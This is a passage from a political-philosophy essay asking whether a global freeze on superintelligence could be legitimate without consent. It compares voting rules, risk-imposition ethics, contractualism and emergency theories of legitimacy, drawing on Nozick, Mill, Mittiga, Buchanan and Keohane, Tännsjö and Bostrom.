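Abizadeh has proposed instead that everyone a decision coerces should have a say in it. A worldwide ban threatens anyone who breaks it, so everyone would get a vote on whether to impose one. A decision to continue developing AI coerces nobody, at least until some AI system takes control, so under this principle a company would not need the world's permission to build superintelligence. The principle therefore protects opponents of a freeze more than people who fear extinction. It could protect opponents even more if only those whom the ban would actually stop count as coerced, because then only AI researchers and their employers could vote, and they might well reject the ban.

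A more conservative approach leaves decisions to the citizens of existing states. People have had more success holding states to account than any other institution, and redrawing state borders tends to cause serious conflict. Under this approach, a majority of the world's people has no more right to bind Americans than a majority of Europeans has to bind the Swiss, so a freeze would need treaties. The approach also leaves some people out. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but has no seat at the United Nations, so its 23 million people would have no voice in a vote of UN members.

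Being affected seems most relevant here, because the main objection to superintelligence is that it might kill people who never agreed to it. Being affected gives everyone a claim to be considered, but it doesn't show that they form a single group whose majority may command the rest.

### Is there a global demos?

Many political philosophers think the world's people do not share the ties that lead a minority to accept majority rule. People who share a nationality are more willing to make sacrifices for each other and may accept being outvoted by fellow citizens they trust, but few people have that relationship with the whole of humanity.

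The political scientist Mathias Koenig-Archibugi is more optimistic. In 2010 he and Christian List argued that whether a group counts as a demos depends mainly on whether it can function together, rather than on what its members have in common. In *The Universal Republic* (2024), he defends a democratic, federal world state that would hold free elections, raise taxes and enforce its laws, but leave most decisions to national and local governments. A freeze on superintelligence would be an obvious task for its global level.

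The traditional objections to a world state are that it would become what Immanuel Kant called a "soulless despotism", or that attempts to create one would lead to civil war. Koenig-Archibugi tested part of this by training a statistical model on 120 years of national history to predict how long democracies last, based on features such as wealth, inequality and religious diversity. He then applied the model to an imaginary country with the characteristics of the whole world. In an article republished by Democracy Without Borders as *A democratic global polity is more feasible and desirable than many think*, he reports that this country would be about as likely to stay democratic as the average country that has been a democracy at some time since 1900.

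This weakens the claim that global democracy would inevitably collapse, but it isn't very reassuring. The average includes many democracies that failed, and citizens of a failed world state would have nowhere else to go. The model also extrapolates a long way, since India, the largest democracy, has less than a fifth of the world's population.

Public support for a democratic world government may be higher than one would expect. The Democracy Without Borders article cites a survey by Farsan Ghassim and Markus Pauli of about 42,000 people in 17 countries, in which majorities in every country except the United States favoured the idea. Koenig-Archibugi warns that many of these supporters might change their minds after considering the implications.

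Even if he is right, his world state would not help a majority bind the countries that matter most to a freeze. He rules out creating it by force because nine countries have nuclear weapons and the world has about 27 million military and paramilitary personnel. States would have to join voluntarily, as the American colonies did. The United States, which has the least enthusiastic public in the survey and the strongest AI companies, could stay out. The world state might then defend its citizens against American superintelligence, but it would have to justify this as protection from harm, because Americans would not have voted in its elections.

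### Counting states, people or both

Without a world state, the easiest way to hold a world vote would be through the United Nations, where each member has one vote. A majority is 97 of 193 members. On the UN's projections for 2026, the 97 smallest members have roughly 285 million people between them, about as many as Indonesia. INED's *All countries*, which uses the same projections, gives a world population of 8.3 billion. States with about 3.4 per cent of humanity could therefore outvote the rest. If each of those governments had the support of just over half its people, the winning side would have the support of 1.7 per cent of humanity.

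The smallest states are unlikely to vote together against all the others, but this extreme case shows that a majority of states is not even rough evidence of a majority of people. Giving each state one vote makes sense as equality between governments, each of which can refuse to sign a treaty. But it fails Christiano's test as a reason for overruling people, because a citizen of Tuvalu would have more than 100,000 times the voting weight of a citizen of India.

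Giving every person one vote would correct that, but if governments cast votes in proportion to population, seven of them could bind the other 186. Worldometer's *most populous countries* puts India and China together at 35 per cent of the world's population, and the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil bring the total to 51 per cent. A worldwide referendum would avoid such blocs, but only where people could campaign and vote freely, and China doesn't hold free national elections.

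Americans are 4.2 per cent of humanity. Even if everyone in both the United States and China voted against a freeze, it could pass with the support of about 63 per cent of everyone else. The rest of the world would have outvoted the two countries most capable of building superintelligence, but would still need their cooperation to stop it from being built.

A double majority requires the support of both most states and most people. The European Union's draft constitution of 2003, which Goodin and List discuss, combined a majority or two thirds of member states, depending on the decision, with three fifths of the population. The Montreal Protocol has a similar rule, requiring majorities of both richer and poorer countries. A worldwide version would prevent small states from binding most of humanity, and a few populous states from binding most states. But each additional requirement also creates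 another way to block a decision. If states representing three fifths of the population had to agree, India, China, the United States and Indonesia could together block a freeze that the other 189 members wanted.

The table shows the smallest share of the world's population whose governments could impose or block a freeze under different rules, if each government votes on behalf of everyone in its country.

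| Votes needed for a freeze | Smallest share that could impose it | Smallest share that could block it |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of states | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Two thirds of states | about 9% | about 1% |
| More than half of people | just over 50% | 50% |
| Two thirds of people | 67% | just over 33% |
| More than half of states and of people | just over 50% | 3.4% |

Of these rules, a double majority best shows whether a freeze has broad support among both governments and populations. But it gives dissenters no reason to accept the result if they deny that the world is a single political community.

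### What a supermajority protects

A supermajority rule requires a set share of votes above one half, such as two thirds. It favours whatever happens when a vote fails, which may not be the cautious option, though people often think of it as a cautious rule for important decisions.

If starting a freeze takes two thirds of the vote, just over one third can keep development going. The 64 per cent of Americans who backed a conditional ban in the Future of Life Institute's poll would have fallen short. The philosopher Brian Barry complained that under such rules the status quo often couldn't win the required majority either.

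Favouring one side is sometimes justified. Criminal courts make conviction difficult because most people think it worse to punish the innocent than to free the guilty. Supporters of a freeze think a similar bias should protect people from extinction, while libertarians think it should protect people from being told what to do. Goodin and List point out that a bias needs its own justification, and so does its size. Anyone proposing a two-thirds threshold would still need to justify both favouring one side and favouring it by that much.

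They also consider requiring a two-thirds majority either to impose a freeze or to approve unrestricted development, with anything less counting as a tie. They prove that no rule can simultaneously treat the options equally, give minorities a veto and avoid ties when one side has more votes. Majority rule provides no minority veto, an ordinary supermajority rule treats the options unequally, and the symmetrical version allows ties.

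A tie is tolerable when nothing has to happen, but a tie over AI means that development continues unless there is some other arrangement. For a mild drug, Goodin and List suggest that regulators endorse it if they are 90 per cent sure it works, ban it if they are 90 per cent sure it does more harm than good, and otherwise allow its sale without endorsement. The equivalent of that middle option for AI might be licensed development below a fixed limit. This would be a fairer fallback than either extreme, but people would still have to agree on the limit, and some would consider any development too dangerous.

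### Lapse or lift

Once a freeze is in place, the rule for ending it determines whether it continues by default. If it lapses after five years unless two thirds vote to renew it, opponents with just over a third of the votes can end it. If it stays in force until two thirds vote to lift it, supporters with just over a third can keep it going. When support is between one third and two thirds, the first rule ends the freeze and the second continues it.

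If each state has one vote, any 65 UN members have a veto. The 65 smallest contain under 1 per cent of humanity. If the freeze expires unless renewed, they could block renewal and expose everyone else to superintelligence, whereas if it lasts until lifted, they could keep it in place and deny everyone else the benefits of superintelligence.

The Statement on Superintelligence is closer to the lifting rule, because it sets conditions for ending the prohibition but no end date. Under a lifting rule, most people might come to oppose the freeze without being able to end it. A lapse rule requires supporters to win approval again, and makes it harder for an enforcement agency to outlast the danger that justified it.

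If renewing a temporary freeze and lifting an open-ended one each required a simple majority, most of the difference between them would disappear. They would still differ if a war or boycott prevented the vote, because the temporary freeze would end and the open-ended one would continue.

Even simple majority rule favours one side over a series of votes if that side's win is irreversible. Supporters of the freeze have to win every renewal, while their opponents may need to win only once, since a company could build superintelligence before the next vote. If each renewal had a 90 per cent chance of passing, the chance of passing ten in a row would be 35 per cent. Opponents can reply that deaths the technology might have prevented during a freeze are irreversible too.

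One compromise is to let a simple majority end the freeze, but only if it wins two votes a year apart. A temporary swing in opinion would then not end the freeze, and no minority could keep it going forever. But at the death rate Bostrom cites, about 62 million people would die between the two votes, and superintelligence might have saved some of them.

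## Is it worse to impose a freeze or to impose the risks of going on?

Neither a freeze nor continued development can have everyone's consent. Under a freeze, a dying patient who wanted superintelligence goes without it. If development continues, a farmer who never wanted superintelligence has to live with the chance that it will kill her and her children. Philosophers call the second case risk imposition, which means exposing others to a chance of harm they have not accepted.

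According to the symmetry argument, the lack of consent counts equally against a freeze, against going on, and against a compromise such as licensed development. Anyone who condemns a freeze merely because some people refuse it must therefore condemn the alternatives too. One imposition may still be worse than the other, so people have to compare what each would do, and to whom.

Each side tends to object only to what the other would impose without consent. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Sam Altman of OpenAI has asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the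 Limits of Governance*, reports a similar argument, that building superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent is an impermissible imposition. A patient could make much the same objection to campaigners whose freeze would delay a cure without the patient's consent.

In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, though not unanimity, before anyone builds superintelligence. He doesn't ask for the same consent before a freeze. That difference is defensible only if building superintelligence is a worse imposition than a freeze.

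Bostrom thinks that imposing the risks of going on is often not the worse choice. He compares superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. If people have 40 years left on average and success would give them 1,400, launching at once raises life expectancy unless the chance of killing everyone exceeds 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit is 33 per cent. But surgeons operate on one consenting patient at a time, whereas launching superintelligence would endanger everyone, including people who had not agreed to it. Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and expects that most people would reject even a 1 per cent risk of dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom's calculation counts only the interests of existing people, and he says that this is not the view he would endorse all things considered.

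### Threats and side effects

Opponents of a freeze can reply that a freeze agency deliberately threatens people, whereas no developer is trying to kill anyone. Most of us do think it is worse to harm someone on purpose than as a side effect. But the lack of intent doesn't excuse an owner whose factory leaks poison into a river.

The distinction between intended harm and side effects also helps opponents of a freeze less than it first appears. A freeze agency deliberately stops developers from doing certain work. The deaths of patients who miss a cure would be a side effect too, and no supporter of a freeze wants them. The people deliberately coerced would mostly lose money and an interesting job. That coercion still needs a justification, and a much stronger one if it extends to imprisoning researchers or bombing data centres.

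### Stopping acts that only might cause harm

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. A ban on superintelligence meets this condition more easily than a ban on dangerous sports, because an engineer who builds it endangers people who have nothing to do with the project. The harm need not be certain, since Mill thought an act was no longer a matter of individual liberty if it brought "a definite risk of damage" to an individual or the public.

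He gave no figure for a definite risk, and such a figure is hard to do without. *Absolutist AI* (2023) points out that a rule against acts that are certain to kill would permit terrible gambles, while a rule against any risk of killing would forbid things nearly everyone accepts. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the examples of driving to work and talking to someone who might catch your flu.

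Häggström would not worry about a one in 10^30 chance of extinction, but at one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths. He cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would tolerate a risk of up to 2 per cent, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because after 35 releases at 2 per cent each, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. The limit has to cover all developers together, which no single company can ensure.

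Mill also worried that governments would abuse any power to prevent harm before it happened. Because poisons have innocent uses, he preferred a register of buyers to a ban. The nearest equivalent for AI is licensing. That might be enough if the main danger is a malicious customer, but registering buyers would do little if the AI itself might kill everyone.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick faced the same problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines a few independent people who enforce their own rights while living among the clients of a private protection agency. An independent might punish a client who had done nothing wrong. Nozick thinks that if this is probable enough, even if it isn't certain, the agency may stop the independent until it has checked the facts. A freeze while scientists check whether superintelligence is safe has a similar structure, but a permanent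 freeze doesn't, because its supporters aren't waiting for an answer.

Nozick also asks whether people may cross someone's boundary if they pay full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off than if the crossing had never happened. Such compensation is at least imaginable after most accidents. After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive it, so developers can't defend the risk by promising compensation.

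Prohibitions also burden the people they restrict. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that Nozick thought a ban on risky private enforcement was morally necessary but required compensation. His best-known example is an epileptic whom others forbid to drive. Driving is an ordinary activity and losing it is a serious disadvantage, so the people who become safer owe him compensation, perhaps the extra cost of taxis. They would owe nothing to someone they had stopped from playing Russian roulette on a stranger.

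Training a superintelligence is hardly an ordinary part of life, so AI companies would probably have no claim under Nozick's principle. Patients could lose far more than the epileptic, but the principle covers only people whose own risky acts others forbid, and nobody has forbidden patients to do anything. Anyone who thinks the world would owe them something needs a different principle.

Nozick does not persuade all libertarians either. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick's defence of even a minimal state fails at every step, and that believers in natural rights should doubt that any state is justified. Those who do would presumably doubt a freeze agency as well.

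### Letting people die and holding back the rescuer

Supporters of a freeze can argue that developers who caused extinction would kill people, whereas a freeze would only let people die of disease. Mill thought that people should normally answer for the harm they do, and only exceptionally for harm they fail to prevent. But a freeze agency would stop others from preventing deaths, so it would do more than let people die, just as a man who holds back a lifeguard does more than let the swimmer drown.

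Responsibility for blocking a rescue depends, though, on what the rescuer was about to do. Police who stop an ambulance for no reason share responsibility if the patient dies, but police who stop one from driving through a crowded market do not. Yet we let ambulances speed, even though this slightly endangers everyone on the road. The distinction between doing and allowing harm gives extra weight to the people a rescue endangers, but we can't apply it to superintelligence without first saying how large the danger is.

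### Comparing complaints one at a time

Contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, offers a way to compare the two sides without adding up everyone's losses. It holds that people should act on principles that no individual could reasonably reject. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains that contractualists find the strongest individual complaint against each option and choose the option whose strongest complaint is weakest. They would therefore save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a headache.

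They disagree about when to measure a complaint. Rüger illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying.

Ex ante contractualists measure complaints before anyone knows the outcome. If full health is worth 10, death 0 and life with a paralysed leg 8, the risky vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child and the safe one 8, so ex ante contractualists choose the risky one. Ex post contractualists consider how people will fare afterwards. About 1,000 children will die from the risky vaccine, and any one of them has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so ex post contractualists choose the safe one.

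### An illustration: a million people and a thousand patients

In a hypothetical population of a million, 1,000 people have a disease that kills a tenth of the surviving patients each year. A new technology would cure them immediately, but launching it now might kill everyone. After a freeze, it would be safe to launch.

Suppose the danger is 1 per cent and the freeze would last a year. Launching now raises a healthy person's chance of dying by 1 percentage point. A patient has a 10 per cent chance of dying from the disease if there is a freeze, but only a 1 per cent chance of dying if the launch goes ahead, so the freeze raises their risk by 9 points. The patient has the stronger complaint beforehand, so ex ante contractualists would launch, even though launching would kill 10,000 people on average and the freeze would kill 100.

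Under these assumptions, the ex ante comparison favours a freeze only when the danger exceeds half of a patient's chance of dying during the delay. The table shows how large the danger must be to favour a freeze when people compare individual complaints and when they count expected deaths.

| Length of freeze | Patient's chance of dying while waiting | Danger needed, comparing complaints | Danger needed, counting deaths |
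|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 5 years | 41% | 20% | 0.04% |
| 10 years | 65% | 33% | 0.07% |

At a danger of 1 per cent, the patients' complaint is the stronger one if the freeze lasts more than about ten weeks.

Ex post contractualists may not be more cautious here. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) suggests that they should count a harm in full when it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it. A year's freeze is nearly certain to lead to the death of at least one of the 1,000 patients. The launch has a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people but will probably kill nobody, so ex post contractualists might discount the complaint against it. If the same 1 per cent risk fell on each person separately, about 10,000 people would almost certainly die, and their complaints would count in full. It seems wrong to take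 10,000 scattered deaths more seriously than a 1 per cent chance of a million deaths.

The ex ante verdict also depends heavily on what people know. If nobody yet knew who had the disease, each person would have only a one in 10,000 chance of dying from it during a year's freeze. Everyone would then prefer the freeze if the danger of going on were above 0.01 per cent, rather than 5 per cent. Rüger objects to this kind of reversal. In his example, a villain will either shoot one hostage dead or disfigure 25 others. Contractualists choose the disfigurement if they can see who would die. If opaque boxes hide the hostages, each has only a one in 26 chance of being the one shot, and ex ante contractualists let the villain shoot. Rüger can't see why hiding the victim's identity should matter. It is also hard to see why a danger 500 times smaller should be enough to justify a freeze just because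 doctors haven't yet made their diagnoses.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints only for objective risk, not for ignorance, so a patient whose illness is undiagnosed keeps the full complaint. But an AI system's design might already determine whether it would kill everyone. The healthy person's complaint against going on would then be either overwhelming or nonexistent, and nobody would know which.

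I think the illustration counts against comparing chances of death in this simple way. The ex ante verdict would be the same for one patient as for a thousand, and one patient certain to die within a month could rule out a month-long freeze unless the danger to everyone else exceeded 50 per cent.

Few people would accept that. One remedy is to consider how many people are affected, and another is to give more weight to being endangered than to not being rescued. If endangerment counted five times as much, the danger needed to justify a year's freeze would fall from 5 per cent to 1 per cent.

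A less effective freeze would be harder to justify. Bostrom warns that a pause might exempt military projects, or that chips and algorithms might keep improving during it, leading to a sudden and more dangerous leap when it ended. If a year's freeze only halved the danger, the danger would have to be about 9.5 per cent, rather than 5 per cent, to outweigh the patients' complaint.

### A fair system of risks

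The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the premise that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by other people, though other considerations can override it. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he argues that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but all of them get to travel. This explains why Decker's everyday risks are usually acceptable even though nobody asks permission for them.

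The current race to build superintelligence probably does not meet Hansson's condition. A farmer in Kenya faces the same danger as a shareholder in California, but has no guarantee of sharing the profits and no say in the decision. A freeze could also fail the condition if it made healthy people safer but left patients worse off and gave them nothing in return.

Governments could build a fair system, whereas they could not get unanimous consent. But Hansson's condition works best for small, repeated risks, where the person who bears a burden today benefits tomorrow. Extinction would end the system, so no later benefit could make up for it. People would also still disagree about whether accepting a given chance of death in return for better medicine was to the farmer's advantage.

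### Who would lose most from a freeze

The old and the seriously ill have the least time to wait. Bostrom adds that the poor also have fewer years left on average, and less to lose from a gamble. Life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest, though the gap in remaining years is smaller because poor countries have younger populations. Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch.

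That conclusion depends on how we measure misfortune. If dying before seventy is a tragedy but living far beyond it adds little, priority goes to the young, who can wait. Bostrom rejects this view, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

His argument about the poor also assumes that new treatments would reach them quickly. Effective combinations of HIV drugs became available in rich countries in 1996, but most Africans who needed them still had none a decade later. If cures from superintelligence spread as slowly, a short freeze would harm poor patients less than rich ones, while extinction would harm both equally.

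Under a freeze, states that are behind in AI would lose their chance to catch up, while the leaders would keep their chips, trained models and experienced engineers. Those states might still prefer a freeze to a race they would probably lose. Their losses would also be among the easiest to repair, because richer countries could pay them and share existing AI systems, much as the Montreal Protocol's fund helped poorer countries give up ozone-depleting chemicals.

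Compensating patients would be much harder. Endörfer illustrates two kinds of payment with the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm to falling aircraft debris. If full compensation is $500,000 and the risk is one in a million, an airline could pay Jeb $500,000 after the accident, or pay everyone under the flight path 50 cents beforehand. The two schemes have the same expected value, but Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell the injured Jeb that his 50 cents had already compensated him.

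A small payment to everyone would be equally inadequate for a patient dying under a freeze. Governments couldn't pay only the people whom superintelligence would have saved, because nobody could identify them. They could instead support everyone with certain diagnoses, paying for their care, their families' lost income and faster research into their diseases. This still wouldn't meet Nozick's standard for patients who died, because no sum could make up for their deaths. Money could most fully compensate shareholders in AI companies, though their claim to compensation is much weaker.

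Governments could also reduce patients' losses from a freeze by exempting AI tools for medicine, as several signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence want. This would weaken the patients' complaint only to the extent that such tools could find the same cures that superintelligence might find.

### A second case: dimming the sun

Häggström considers geoengineering perhaps the closest parallel to releasing superhuman AI, because it could affect virtually everyone. Stratospheric aerosol injection, one proposed method, would spread reflective particles high in the atmosphere to cool the planet. In *Governing Prometheus*, Hofbauer (2024) asks how to judge whether even research into it is desirable. A central worry is that the prospect of a technical fix would weaken support for cutting emissions, which would harm people who never agreed to the research. But banning the research could also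 harm people who never agreed to the ban, such as farm labourers in hot countries, if warming became severe and nobody knew whether the particles were safe.

Unlike most patients waiting for a cure, the labourers would be suffering from warming that other people's emissions had caused. Rich countries that banned the research might therefore be blocking a remedy for harm they had caused.

Research and use are also easier to separate for stratospheric spraying than for superintelligence. A small outdoor test would have no noticeable effect on the climate, and the particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two. Governments could therefore ban large-scale spraying while allowing research, whereas training a superintelligence might itself be the dangerous step. The separation isn't complete, because research can create institutions and interests that make a technology hard to abandon.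 Hofbauer judges such lock-in by which values become locked in and whether people can reverse them, rather than treating it as wrong in itself. The same test would apply to an agency enforcing a freeze.

In 2021 Sweden's state-owned space company called off a balloon flight for a Harvard geoengineering project after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people. The flight would only have tested equipment and would not have released any particles. Harvard ended the project in 2024. The Saami had a good claim to be consulted about experiments above their homeland, but people in hotter countries, who might one day have needed the results, had no part in the decision.

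## Can preventing catastrophe justify a freeze without consent?

Some supporters of a freeze think consent stops mattering once extinction is a real possibility, because people in mortal danger need protection before they need to settle who authorized it. Several philosophers have developed this idea into a theory of legitimacy, in which rulers earn the right to rule by providing things people need, such as protection. If they are right, showing that a freeze would prevent a catastrophe would both justify it in Simmons's sense and help establish the enforcers' right to enforce it.

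### Safety first

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that, without a common power over them, people live in a war of all against all, so they should accept any government strong enough to end it. He conceded that an unchecked ruler might persecute the innocent, but thought perpetual war would be much worse. Two governments are in a similar position if they race to build superintelligence because neither trusts the other to stop. A power able to stop both would end their race, as Hobbes's sovereign ends the war between individuals.

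Hobbes held that subjects keep the right to save their own lives, so a man may disobey a ruler who orders him to go without food or medicine he needs to live. A patient dying under a freeze could claim the same liberty and support a secret laboratory, though the case is less clear for a cure that nobody has invented than for existing medicine. But Hobbes also thought a ruler could have the right to punish a subject who did no wrong by refusing. On this view, the agency could still enforce the freeze against the patient even though he had no duty to obey it.

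Bernard Williams, a twentieth-century philosopher, agreed with Hobbes that securing order and protection is the first question of politics. He called it first because a society must solve it before it can solve any other, but he denied that solving it is always enough. He thought rulers must also use their power in ways their subjects can accept, and must not become a source of terror themselves.

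In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, the political theorist Ross Mittiga (2021) distinguishes two levels of legitimacy. A government has foundational legitimacy if it protects its citizens and can continue to do so. It has contingent legitimacy if it uses its power acceptably, which today usually means respecting democracy and individual rights. Mittiga calls the second level contingent because the standards for acceptable use of power change. In the seventeenth century, for example, Robert Filmer argued that kings were legitimate if they could trace their descent from Adam.

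In a stable country the two levels rarely conflict, because the government can both protect people and hold elections. In a war or an epidemic they may conflict, and Mittiga then puts safety first, because democracy and rights can't last long where people can't survive. He concludes that a government may relax or suspend any democratic procedures or rights that prevent it from dealing with a serious and credible threat. His examples include Abraham Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus during the American Civil War and democracies' limits on movement and assembly during the COVID-19 pandemic. For climate change, he considers restricting meat, censoring disinformation and overturning referendums that rejected carbon taxes.

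Mittiga presents this argument as a warning about what happens when governments let emergencies develop, and he doesn't endorse authoritarian rule. But by the same reasoning, a government could legitimately close its AI laboratories even after its own voters had rejected a ban. And if superintelligence really threatened everyone, an elected government that let companies build it would lose its legitimacy, however well it respected rights.

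It would not follow that anyone else gained authority over that government's citizens. Brinkmann (2025), in *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*, a review of Mittiga's book of that title, finds it unclear what the theory implies for international institutions or relations between states. He also notes the odd result that Bangladesh's government would seem illegitimate because it may lack the power to protect its people from warming that other countries caused. Superintelligence would extend that result to nearly every government, because few could stop a laboratory in California or Beijing from building it. It seems more sensible to say that these governments have a grievance against the countries that endanger them. That grievance may entitle them to protect themselves, but it does not give them a right to rule those countries.

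### Doing better by obeying

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority applies across borders more easily because it doesn't start from a state and its citizens. In his "service conception", an authority exists to serve the people it directs. It has authority over you in some area if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following its directives than by relying on your own judgement.

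Suppose the head of an AI company wants every company to stop, but fears that if she stops alone, a more careless rival will take the lead. She would do better under an agency that stopped everyone, even if she knew far more about AI than its staff, because she needs the agency to coordinate the companies.

Raz's test is harder to apply to an engineer who doubts the danger. It depends on whether she would in fact do better by obeying, whatever she believes. The agency therefore has authority over her if she is wrong about the danger, even though she sincerely disagrees, but it may have none if she is right. The test can't be used to decide between her and the agency until someone knows how dangerous superintelligence is.

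Allen Buchanan (2002) argues in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* that being an authority in Raz's sense doesn't give someone the right to use force. You may do well to follow a car mechanic's advice, but she has no right to force you to. Buchanan defines political legitimacy as being morally justified in making and enforcing laws while suppressing rivals who would do the same. He holds that only a democratic government can meet this standard where people could authorize one democratically. He allows that undemocratic rule can be legitimate where democracy isn't yet possible, partly to cover places where the state has collapsed and someone must restore order. A freeze agency could try to invoke this exception, since the world has no institutions through which everyone could authorize it, but it would still have to show that its use of force was justified.

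### A standard for global institutions

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) set out what a global body would need, instead of democracy, to be legitimate. They were writing about institutions such as the World Trade Organization and the Security Council. They reject requiring every state's consent, because that would give a "legitimacy veto to tyrannies". They also reject requiring global democracy, because no worldwide public exists to exercise it.

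On their view, people should presume that a global institution is illegitimate unless democratic states that respect rights continue to consent to it. It must also avoid persistent violations of the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and subsistence, provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and follow its declared procedures and pursue its declared aims. Finally, outsiders must be able to get the information they need to criticize it and press it to revise its goals. MIRI's draft treaty would do badly on this last requirement, since its Executive Council could ignore every suggestion from the other parties.

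The consent requirement is only a presumption, so one democracy can't always block an institution. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of a body to restrain unjust wars, which would hardly lose its legitimacy because a democracy waging such a war opposed it. Supporters of a freeze could say the same about American opposition, arguing that building superintelligence endangers foreigners as an unjust war does. But the American government disputes the danger from superintelligence, whereas an invasion is visible.

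A freeze agency that could order strikes on data centres would have a great deal of coercive power, which is also a reason to demand more of it than of the World Trade Organization. Buchanan and Keohane think philosophers' usual standards for states are too strong for global institutions, but they have in mind institutions that generally don't have such power.

### Despotism as a last resort

Tännsjö's plan for a Security Council coup meets almost none of these conditions. In *Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism* (Tännsjö, 2019), he says he once hoped for gradual progress towards an elected world government, but gave up because global warming leaves too little time. Each country gains most if the others cut emissions and it doesn't, so he expects treaties to fail. He got the idea of a coup in 2018, when the Council's members met at a country house in Sweden and he realized that they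 were ordinary people who might simply agree among themselves.

Tännsjö's global despotism would deal only with the problems global warming causes, because otherwise it would soon fall into disrepute. It would allow no secession and would enforce its decisions with sanctions and the armies of powerful members. It would also give people a world government to democratize. The world's people do not yet form a demos, but they would all have the same ruler and could demand a say in what it did. Tännsjö expects the despots to offer democracy because they would need people's willing cooperation.

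The coup would be unnecessary if the great powers' governments supported it, because they could pass a binding resolution instead. If they opposed it, they could recall their diplomats, and the new rulers would have no army. Tännsjö could reply that a coup would last, whereas states can leave a treaty, but it would last only if someone could make the great powers comply. His hope for democracy is also doubtful. Despots who need people's cooperation may offer them a vote, or they may use better surveillance to rule without one.

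### Would Rawls's parties insist on democracy?

In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons make a more cautious case against requiring democracy. They return to Rawls's imaginary representatives, who don't know which generation they belong to. The representatives would want earlier generations to have kept humanity alive. They would also know that most voters are poorly informed, that many reason badly about politics, and that elected politicians favour policies that pay off before the next election. Rawls thought the representatives would demand equal political rights for everyone. Porter and Gibbons argue that the representatives have reason to leave the question open, so that societies can try other systems, such as choosing legislators by lot, and compare the results.

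They don't claim to know that any other system would do better, or that this reason outweighs Rawls's arguments for democracy. They also keep all of Rawls's other basic liberties, which would exclude Tännsjö's despots. They compare the representatives to a gambler who sees a horse limp past with three legs in casts. He hasn't seen the other horses, but he has reason to doubt that this one will win every race.

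The argument gives little support to an undemocratic freeze. When one society experiments with its constitution, people can compare the results with those of societies that kept theirs, but a worldwide authority would leave no other society for comparison. The complaint about short-sighted voters also fits AI badly, at least in the United States, where 64 per cent of respondents to FLI's poll backed a conditional ban that their government rejects. If voters are more cautious than their government, taking power away from them may make a freeze less likely.

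### States that refuse safeguards

Bostrom considers a biological technology so powerful that one malicious person could use it to kill billions. He thinks that if even one state refused to monitor its citizens closely enough to prevent this, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, the refusal would be unacceptable. Such a state would be "analogous to a 'failed state'" that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if it governed well in other respects. Other states would have grounds for complaint, and an effective global institution could compel it to act.

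The comparison is persuasive for a technology that almost anyone could use to start a deadly pandemic, and Bostrom's argument assumes a world in which devastation is almost certain by default. But a government that refuses to freeze work on superintelligence may have full control of its laboratories and expect them to do good. Calling it a failed state would first require showing that those laboratories were about as dangerous as a pandemic germ.

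Bostrom supports only a narrow policing power within countries, to suppress activities that "a very large supermajority" of the population strongly disapproves of. Building superintelligence is not yet one of those activities. He sets no supermajority condition on institutions that would stop states from racing to develop dangerous technologies.

He also says that being able to stabilize the world need not mean being able to do so "using only fully legitimate means". For his hypothesis, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency. He is describing what would work, and his wording concedes that such a scheme might be illegitimate.

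Bostrom doesn't say whether the world should create these powers of surveillance and global governance. He lists serious dangers, including a world government that a harmful ideology captures and nobody can replace, and offers "no judgment about the overall balance". He thinks the case for these powers is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and he regards the hypothesis as an open question. Someone who thinks the hypothesis is half as likely as he does should therefore give that case about half the weight.

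### Who decides how much danger is too much?

The arguments of Hobbes, Mittiga and Bostrom all require someone to determine that the danger is great enough. Mittiga's distinction also requires this judgement to come before ordinary politics, and Brinkmann doubts that it can. Every society tolerates some crime, disorder and risk, and how much to tolerate is one of the main things its citizens argue about. If so, a government can't settle what safety requires before asking whether its methods are acceptable, because deciding what safety requires already involves deciding which methods are acceptable.

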